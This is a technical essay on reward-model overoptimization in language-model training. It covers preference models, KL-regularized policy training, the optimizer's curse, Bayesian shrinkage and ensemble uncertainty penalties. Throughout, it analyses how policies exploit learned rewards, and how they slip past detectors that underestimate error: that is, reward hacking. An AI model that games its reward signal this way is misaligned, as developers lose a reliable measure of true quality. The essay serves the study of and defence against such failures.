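# Uncertainty penalties and out-of-distribution detectors in reward learning under optimization pressure

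## Reward models, the policies trained on them, and penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Reward learning trains AI systems towards a quality that nobody can write down as a formula. People, or AI systems standing in for them, compare outputs, and a network learns to predict their judgements. Another system then trains to produce outputs that the network scores highly. For language models, the network is called the reward model and the system in training is called the policy, which is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. The true reward is the quality that the designers actually want.

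A reward model only estimates true reward, and optimizing a policy strongly for its scores tends to produce outputs that it scores too highly. A common defence subtracts a penalty from the score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain, or when the output looks unlike its training data. But the policy is then optimized against the penalty as well.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which one the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, but the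 comparison does not record how much better it was or why.

To get from such records to a numerical score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

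Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it about 0.95. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

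The loss depends only on differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The loss also constrains the network only on outputs that resemble those in the comparisons. For other outputs, the network extrapolates from whatever features separated preferred outputs from rejected ones, and these can be poor guides to quality. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

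### Training the policy, and measuring how hard

Policy training starts from an existing model, the reference policy, here written π₀. Developers rarely maximize the reward model's score alone. The standard objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over outputs y drawn from the policy π. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that produces only a tenth of what the reference policy produces, in the same proportions as before, makes each of those outputs ten times as likely and so sits log 10, or about 2.3 nats, away.

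The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy with every output reweighted by the exponential of its score. A small β means strong optimization. Real training only approximates this solution, usually by reinforcement learning: the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones somewhat more likely.

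The exponential can make a rare output likely if its score is high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4, but a spurious feature earns it the highest score. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on the reference policy's ordinary outputs. But by the formula above, the bad output becomes more likely than the best one once its lead in score exceeds β · log(0.49/0.02), or about 3.2β, which always happens if β is low enough.

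Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize, with no training at all: draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats it, like KL-regularized training, as a reweighting of the base policy towards high-reward samples, with n as the knob for optimization strength. A standard formula converts n into nats:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

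Best-of-512 therefore moves at most about 5.2 nats from the original model. Many papers wrote the formula as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat one. Long free-form answers mostly meet that condition, but short or formulaic ones may not.

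### Overoptimization

For a long time it was hard to measure how true reward changes as the policy moves away, because this takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using the gold model only to measure the result.

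The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, flattened, and fell. That last stage, with the reward model's score still going up and true reward going down, is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data; a determines the initial gain and b determines the decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times as many nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it held. This successful prediction makes the fit more convincing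 than most.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, no reward model did much better than chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raising the KL penalty in reinforcement learning had an effect like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence, though the paper warns that this result could be sensitive to training settings. It also warns against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

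Selection explains part of the gap between proxy and gold reward, because an output chosen for its high proxy score is more likely than others to owe some of that score to error. If the errors were well-behaved noise, independent of quality, selecting on the proxy score would still improve true reward, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the policy's outputs drifting away from the proxy's training data, which weakens the link between proxy score and true reward. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. It is also the main reason to hope that a detector of unfamiliar outputs could help.

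These problems are not limited to the small reward models of 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, running best-of-n up to 8,192. The highest gold score that a proxy could support grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data also pushes the peak outward, but slowly. In the paper's theoretical model, the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data supports at most about six more nats.

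Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the rise and fall in a more current kind of training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric). Every 20 steps, they graded the policy's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is not ground truth, and its own bias could account for some of the decline if that bias shifted as the policy changed. A fixed bias would raise or lower all the scores equally, so it could not explain the decline.

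### Learned rewards in training today

Separate reward models that output a single number have become less common since 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward used after pretraining: human feedback, checks against a known answer (mostly in mathematics and coding), and rubrics scored by a language model. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese model, describes using simple rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which judges by producing text, guided by rubrics. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

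Such a judge is still a learned estimate of quality, and it can fail in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of such judges and rated the stories with a larger, fixed gold judge. When the training judge reasoned before its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (a scale computed from pairwise wins) and ended at 501. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size tried, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal.

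Adding an exact checker does not always correct the problems with a learned reward. In one experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a policy was trained on a frozen reward model that graded each step of a mathematical solution. The policy stopped marking its final answers in the required format, and accuracy fell by 0.365, to 0.043. With an added reward for correct final answers, accuracy was still only 0.040.

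Removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods of this type, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Subtracting a penalty

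If the damage comes from outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, the obvious move is to make those outputs less attractive. Let u(x, y) be the output of a detector, meaning any function that scores how unfamiliar or unreliable an output is. The policy then trains on the penalized score

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y),

where λ sets how many points of reward a unit of suspicion costs. A filter that rejects suspicious outputs outright is the extreme case, with a penalty of zero below some threshold and an unlimited one above it.

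An uncertainty penalty is based on an estimate of the reward model's error, such as the disagreement among several reward models trained on the same preferences. A novelty penalty is based on how much the output differs from familiar data, regardless of the reward model's score. It can be measured, for example, by the base model's probability for the text. An output can score high on one measure and low on the other. The reward for an ordinary-looking answer may be uncertain if the question divides annotators, while a string of gibberish may be very novel yet get the same high score from every reward model in the group. A novelty penalty may also wrongly lower the reward for an original, correct proof.

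The reward model may score an output accurately or overrate it (underrated outputs matter less here, since the policy avoids them). The detector is right if it gives a low penalty to an accurately scored output and a high penalty to an overrated one. The table illustrates the four possible cases with invented numbers, using λ = 1 and a true reward of 2 for accurately scored outputs and 0 for overrated ones.

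| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | Good output, no penalty: r = 2, u = 0, s = 2. The policy moves towards it and true reward rises. | False alarm: r = 2, u = 3, s = −1. The policy moves away and loses some good outputs. |
| Reward model wrong | Overrated output, heavy penalty: r = 4, u = 4, s = 0. The policy moves away. | Joint failure: r = 4, u = 0, s = 4. The policy moves towards it and true reward falls. |

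Of the two cells with high scores, the joint failure has the higher one. Joint failures are rare under the reference policy, but the exponential in the formula for the best policy can outweigh their rarity. Suppose that the reference policy produces outputs from the top-left cell 90% of the time, false alarms 5%, overrated outputs that the detector catches 4.99%, and joint failures 0.01%. With β = 1 and no penalty, the best policy gives overrated outputs 28% of the probability. The penalty cuts that to under 1%. With the penalty still in place, lowering β to 0.2 gives joint failures 71% of the probability. The average penalized score rises from 1.98 to 3.42, while the average true reward falls from 1.98 to 0.58, well below the untrained reference policy's 1.9. This is the same overoptimization curve as before, with s in place of r.

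The same penalty can look excellent or useless depending on how hard the policy optimized during testing. Any claim that a detector prevents overoptimization should include the amount of optimization tested, given as KL divergence in nats or as n in best-of-n sampling.

The example also suggests how much a detector can help. If a policy produces only outputs from some set, in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p) nats, where p is the set's probability under the reference policy. If the reward model badly overrates one output in 100, a policy that produces only those outputs is 4.6 nats from the reference policy. If a detector misses one in 100 of the overrated outputs, a policy that produces only the missed ones is 9.2 nats away. If the detector misses all of them, because it fails wherever the reward model does, the distance stays at 4.6 nats.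 Even 9.2 nats is within the roughly 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000 sampling.

A reward with a penalty attached is still a learned score, so a policy can exploit it just as it could exploit the original reward. The penalty makes exploitation harder only if the detector and the reward model make mistakes on different outputs. This must also hold for the outputs the policy produces during training, which are a very unusual sample.

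## Why selecting the top score overstates quality, and what Bayesian shrinkage corrects

Anyone who chooses the highest of several imperfect estimates should expect that estimate to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. The outputs that a policy reaches by optimizing a score are unusual for the same reason, which has little to do with neural networks. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their remedy, Bayesian shrinkage, determines how much to deduct from a noisy score, so it is a natural standard for judging uncertainty penalties.

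### Choosing the maximum

Give each candidate output a true quality q and a score r. The scores are unbiased if, for given qualities, the errors r − q average zero. Let i be the output with the highest score and j the output with the highest quality. Then

rᵢ − qᵢ ≥ rᵢ − qⱼ ≥ rⱼ − qⱼ.

The first inequality holds because no output is better than j, and the second because no output scores higher than i. The last term averages zero because the errors do not affect which output is j. The error in the winning score therefore averages zero or more. This proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which also reproduce several of Smith and Winkler's examples.

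If three options are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is 0.85 too high on average. With ten options it is 1.54 too high. The overstatement is largest when the options are equal, because then error alone determines which one wins. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the overstatement falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper reported 0.22 for this last case, but their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced that figure to a faulty simulation, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the true values move apart.

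Errors that all candidates share do less harm. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no bias. (An error that several reward models share on a single output is another matter, and a worse one.)

Suppose that a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have variance 2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the top score averages about 2.5 · √2, or 3.5. Because quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, they also contribute equally, on average, to the top score. The true quality of the top-scoring answer therefore averages about 1.8, half its average score.

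The best of the 100 answers is worth about 2.5, so selecting by score also gives up about 0.7 of quality. This loss from not picking the best answer is called regret. It is the difference between how far the winning score exceeds the winner's own value (about 1.8) and how far it exceeds the best available value (about 1.0). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these three quantities for A/B tests, randomized experiments in which companies compare versions of a product. A method that corrects one of them does not necessarily improve the others.

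In this example the optimizer still chose well. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) also stresses that the decision itself may be fine even though the forecast is over-optimistic. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the winning score rises to about 5.4 and the winning answer's true quality to 2.7. The upper bound on KL divergence rises from 3.6 to 8.2 nats, and true reward improves throughout.

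Selecting the top score can lead to a worse choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Choosing the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50. *A normative theory of luck* describes the extreme version, a 1991 model of competition between firms. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Reward models probably have the same problem, since their errors tend to be larger on outputs unlike their training data.

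### Shrinking a score towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each score with what one would have expected before seeing it. Let the prior for an output's quality be normal with mean m and variance τ², and let the score equal the quality plus normal error with variance σ². (Here σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model.) By Bayes' rule, the probability density of q given r is proportional to

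exp(−(q − m)²/(2τ²)) · exp(−(r − q)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in q, so the posterior distribution is also normal, and its mean is the point where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − q)/τ² + (r − q)/σ² = 0, and therefore

E[q | r] = m + k(r − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. For the 100 answers, k is one half, which shrinks the winning score of 3.5 to 1.8, the correct value. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) cites a noisier case from drug testing, with a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 4. In that case, k is one fifth for every compound, including the one that looks best.

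Selection does not bias the posterior mean as it does the raw score. Let R stand for all the scores together. Each output's posterior mean is its average quality over all the situations that would produce R. The selection rule uses only R, so once R is known, learning which output won adds no information, and the winner's average quality given R is still its posterior mean. The raw scores are unbiased in the sense that each one averages to the output's true quality when the true qualities are held fixed, but when the developers choose, they know the scores and not the qualities.

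The argument requires that the posterior use all the relevant data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, contrast two cases from A/B testing at Meta. The ordinary posterior needs no adjustment when a team tests many different product changes and launches those with good results, but it does when the team tests one change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed. A language model judge can create the second case. If its verdicts on the same answer vary and the training code keeps only the most favourable one, shrinking that verdict as if it were the only one will leave it too high.

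The prior must also be right. The proof averages over the analyst's chosen prior, so it guarantees little if good outputs are rarer than the analyst assumed. Ben-Haim sees the main problem with the remedy as knowing where these probability distributions come from. A deliberately vague prior does not solve this problem. With a prior standard deviation of 10 and an error standard deviation of 1, k is 0.99, so almost all of the curse remains.

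Still, the formula can work well when there are data to estimate k from. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. To measure the true effect, Hu and Tang scored candidates on 600 separate questions. With 16 questions for selection, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking them by a factor estimated from the loop's own records brought the average within 0.6 points of the true one, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise. The normal formula was too optimistic where a few catastrophic rewrites gave the true effects a heavy tail.

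### What a penalty adds to a correct estimate

If every output has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies all differences between scores by k and doesn't change the ranking. Best-of-n picks the same output, but developers expect less of it. In KL-regularized training, scores enter through exp(r/β), so multiplying them by k has the same effect as raising β to β/k. A detector doesn't help in this case, because all the scores are equally reliable.

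When errors are unequal, shrinkage changes the ranking. It subtracts (1 − k)(r − m) from each score. For a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 4 loses 2 points if the error's standard deviation is 1, and 3.6 points if it is 3. The usual penalty, λ · u, subtracts the same amount from a very high score as from an ordinary one with equal uncertainty. It also lowers poor scores that shrinkage would raise. For example, shrinkage raises a score of −4 to −0.4 when the error's standard deviation is 3.

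Developers who want the highest expected true reward should rank outputs by their posterior means and ignore the remaining uncertainty. Any further penalty for uncertainty would sometimes make them choose an output with a lower expected reward because they are surer of it. They may want that if a terrible output does more harm than an excellent one does good, but then the definition of true reward should include the extra harm. The only other reason for a penalty is to correct for errors in the posterior means.

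One such defect is a prior that ignores the kind of output being scored. Most possible strings of text are worthless, so an output unlike anything a competent writer produces deserves a low prior mean. A novelty penalty can substitute for lowering the prior mean, m. But lowering m by one point lowers the posterior mean by 1 − k, which is 0.9 points when the error is 3 and only 0.2 points when it is 0.5. A fixed novelty penalty will therefore be too heavy where the reward model is reliable, or too light where it is not.

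In Hu and Tang's loops, a rewrite had a low prior chance of helping. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the setting. With independent errors, the best rule for a single round is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −m · σ²/τ², where m is the mean true effect of a rewrite, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If m is −2 points, τ is 2, and σ is 5, the threshold is a gain of 12.5 points. Over whole runs, however, a rule of this type did not beat accepting any positive gain. One possible reason, Hu and Tang suggest, is that the loops reused their selection questions, which inflated the current instruction's score, and this inflation may have acted as a threshold of its own.

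A penalty can also hedge against unknown errors in the reward estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a pessimistic best-of-n that picks the output with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. Each output's score is s = r − λu, where u is the standard error of the reward estimate r and the confidence level sets λ. The penalty works to the extent that u is large where r is wrong.

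### Selection on underestimated uncertainty

But u is an estimate too. Write u = u* + d, where u* is the correct uncertainty and d is the detector's error, and write r = q + e. The penalized score becomes

s = (q − λu*) + (e − λd).

The second bracket is the error in s, so selecting for a high s also selects for a large error. The winning outputs will tend to have overestimated rewards (high e) and underestimated uncertainty (negative d), which means the optimizer's curse now applies to the penalized reward, as it did to the reward without a penalty.

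Shrinkage is just as vulnerable when the detector underestimates the error. Suppose again that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and that an output has a score of 4. If the true standard deviation of the error is 3, the score should shrink to 4/(1 + 9) = 0.4. If the detector reports 0.5, the score shrinks only to 4/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2. The output is then chosen over one with a score of 3 and a true error of 0.5, which correctly shrinks to 2.4, even though the second output's expected quality is six times as high.

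Such outputs can be rare. Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's outputs have an error of 0.5, which the detector reports correctly, and 1% have an error of 3, which the detector also reports as 0.5. The table gives the result for outputs at each score.

| Score | Estimate after shrinkage | Share with understated error | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 8% | 2.2 |
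| 4 | 3.2 | 49% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 96% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | over 99% | 0.6 |

True quality rises, peaks at a score a little above 3, and collapses, while the shrunken estimate keeps climbing. Every error in the example is symmetric, independent of quality and zero on average. The collapse comes entirely from the outputs whose errors are larger than reported. About one output in 190 scores above 3 and one in 1,750 scores above 5, so best-of-n sampling would pass the peak well within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. (Heavy-tailed errors, of which this mixture is a mild imitation, can do more damage.)

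How much to trust an extreme score depends on whether extreme quality or extreme error is more common. Mudd and colleagues use a prior that allows for occasional very large effects, so their method barely shrinks extreme results. When the typical effect size and the error are both 1, it shrinks a measured effect of 10 to 9.6, while the formula for a normal prior would give 5. This suits randomized experiments, where the size of the error is well known and a huge effect is probably real. For a reward model under optimization, a huge score is more likely to be a mistake, so the same rule would barely correct the scores that most need it.

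### An accurate model with a large curse

The errors discussed so far have been random, but a reward model's errors are mostly systematic. It gives the same output the same wrong score each time, and a second model trained on similar data may repeat the mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much harm such errors can do even when a model passes the usual checks. The paper studies the use of predictive models to choose treatments, prices or placements and then to estimate how well those choices will work.

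The only decision in their construction is a dose t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from zero to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to zero at t = 1. The data are unlimited noiseless observations at doses spread evenly over the range. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and least squares gives it a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the height of the peak. Because the slope is positive, the analyst picks t = 1.

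If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 with a height of 10, the model predicts an outcome of 9.95 at the chosen dose, where the true outcome is zero. Its mean squared error is still only about 0.33, a typical error of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Moving the peak to 0.9999 cuts the mean squared error to 0.0033 but leaves the overestimate at nearly 10. Raising the peak can make the overestimate arbitrarily large, and moving it closer to 1 keeps the average error small.

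Bastani and colleagues also count the model as calibrated, but it is calibrated on average over historical doses, and that average no longer applies once the optimizer chooses the dose. Splitting the data does not help, because each half yields the same line. Models trained on separate samples would therefore agree perfectly at t = 1, where the training data are as dense as anywhere else. Neither an uncertainty penalty based on disagreement nor a novelty penalty based on density would detect that t = 1 is the worst decision available.

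A second construction produces a spurious gain even though its model family, unlike the straight line, contains the truth. The cause is regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small to make them stable. Refugees go to one of two locations, and their outcomes depend on a personal characteristic but not on the location. Nearly everyone in the data went to the same place, so the data barely distinguish an effect of the characteristic from an effect specific to that place. Regularization splits the estimated effect equally between the two. The fitted model then predicts gains from matching people to locations, though none exist. If the rarer placement keeps getting rarer as the data grow, the average prediction error can shrink to nothing while the spurious gain persists. With a fixed mix of placements, more data would eventually remove it.

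Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the drop at the end of the dose range is artificially sharp, but they argue that realistic problems with many variables give an optimizer more room to find such regions. In their simulation of refugee placement among 43 locations, no assignment policy could raise expected employment, by design, yet the standard method reported gains of around 60%. A language model chooses among far more options than this simulation offered.

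Their preferred check uses real outcomes, reweighted by how much more often the new policy would make each decision than the old one. In reward learning, this would mean reweighting human ratings of the reference policy's outputs by π/π₀. For a policy 5 nats from the reference, the typical weight on its own outputs is around e⁵, or 150, so a small fraction of the ratings would determine the result. Rating new outputs from the trained policy is usually more practical.

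A Bayesian treatment of the dose problem would not have helped either, because with unlimited data the posterior settles on the best straight line and its uncertainty goes to zero everywhere, including at t = 1. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that Bayesian estimates do not remove this form of the problem, reversing Demski's earlier view. The usual guarantees need realizability, meaning that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski puts more trust in calibrated learning, which corrects estimates that have repeatedly proved too high, but adds that extreme values remain a concern because the learner has rarely encountered them. One reply is to secure realizability by using a set of hypotheses so large that it surely includes the truth. The prior over those hypotheses then largely determines how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar outputs.

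### Confidence intervals for a winner

Some statistical methods correct for selection without a prior, and they could in principle fix the pessimistic form of best-of-n. Its lower bounds may each hold with 95% probability, yet the bound for the selected output may fail far more than 5% of the time. The simplest correction is to widen all the intervals until they hold simultaneously with 95% probability. For 100 candidates with normal errors, this increases the margin from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations.

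The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024) introduce in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, avoids much of this extra width when few candidates are close to the top. It tests each possible set of true values against the observed scores. A candidate whose supposed value is far below the best gets a wide margin, at least half its distance from the best. Its score is very unlikely to miss the supposed value by more than that margin, so nearly all of the permitted 5% failure rate remains for the close competitors, whose margins can be narrower. The winner's interval consists of all its values that belong to at least one set that passes its test. If all candidates are tied, the interval matches the simple repair, and if one is far ahead, it approaches the ordinary interval. The correction allows any dependence among the errors.

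Widening the margin to cover every candidate is manageable for best-of-n, because the required margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. A million candidates need about 5.5 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of candidates, because the policy changes with every update and searches among all the texts it could write. There are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token texts with a vocabulary of 100,000, and covering them all would need a margin of about 107 standard deviations, which would make the bound useless. Scores of similar texts are correlated, which would reduce the required margin, but nobody knows the correlations well enough to say by how much.

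More fundamentally, Zrnic and Fithian assume unbiased scores and a known limit on how often errors of each size occur. A reward model's systematic error on an unfamiliar output violates these assumptions, though random measurement noise can satisfy them. Bastani and colleagues make the same objection to selection corrections generally. To bound such errors for the best of 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, developers would need true quality labels to learn how large the errors get in about one output in 20,000.

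The method is better suited to a later stage, when developers have trained several policies and want to report the quality of the best one. The list is then short, and fresh human ratings of each policy's outputs are unbiased apart from any bias of the raters themselves. Even a small fresh sample helps. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final score on 16 reused questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

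## How reward uncertainty is estimated and turned into a penalty

An uncertainty penalty needs a quantity that is higher where the reward model is wrong. Measuring the error directly would require the true reward, so each method substitutes something it can compute during training: disagreement among several models, distance from the training data, or a spread that the network has learned to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind this substitution, which is that the expected gap between learned and true reward must stay below some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. The methods for language models depend on some version of the same assumption, though their papers seldom state it. In Singha's experiments, which used grid worlds with simulated annotators, discounting uncertain rewards cut reward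 hacking by up to 93.6%.

### Several reward models and three ways to combine them

The most common method trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model on identical preference data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They then compared three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, rₖ of one output:

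mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst-case optimization: min rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted optimization: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The mean includes no penalty, so one member's large overestimate still pulls it up. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates the output, and it has no coefficient to tune, but a low score from any one member can rule out a good answer. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. Variance is in squared units, so the right λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If all scores double, λ must halve to keep the same ranking.

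### One formula behind the three rules

These rules look like separate heuristics, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. Let p be a probability distribution over the possible rewards of a single output, for example one that puts equal weight on each member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

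r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let q* be proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low rewards, and let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] be its normalizing constant. Writing out the KL divergence between q and q* shows that, for every q,

E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β · log C.

The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only at q = q*. The minimum is therefore

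r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β goes to zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives worst-case optimization. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β). Other distributions add terms that depend on skewness and tail weight.

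A second derivation in the paper uses Bayes' rule and reaches the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty raises the effective reward. It shifts rewards so that none exceeds zero, then treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an output counts as a success. Averaging that probability over p, with the reference policy as the prior, gives an effective reward of +β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) when p is normal. The variance term is positive because a possible high score raises the average of exp(r/β) more than an equally likely low score lowers it.

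The Bayesian branch, the mean rule and the pessimistic branch all reweight the reference policy by an average of the members' factors exp(rᵢ/β), and they differ only in which average they use. The Bayesian branch uses the arithmetic mean, the mean rule uses the geometric mean, and the pessimistic branch uses the harmonic mean, which is the smallest of the three unless all members agree. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty without the assumption of an adversary.

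Suppose ten reward models score an output whose true reward is 0. Eight give it a 4 and two give it a 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic branch, exact | 3.06 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 3.07 | 1.92 | −9.6 |
| Bayesian branch | 3.32 | 3.78 | 3.98 |

An honest output that all ten models score 2 keeps that score under every rule. At β = 10, only the minimum ranks the honest output above the other output. At β = 1, the exact formula and the variance rule do too, though the variance rule does so narrowly. At β = 0.1, the variance rule scores the other output far below any score that a member gave it, so a policy would get more reward for an output that all ten models score at −9.

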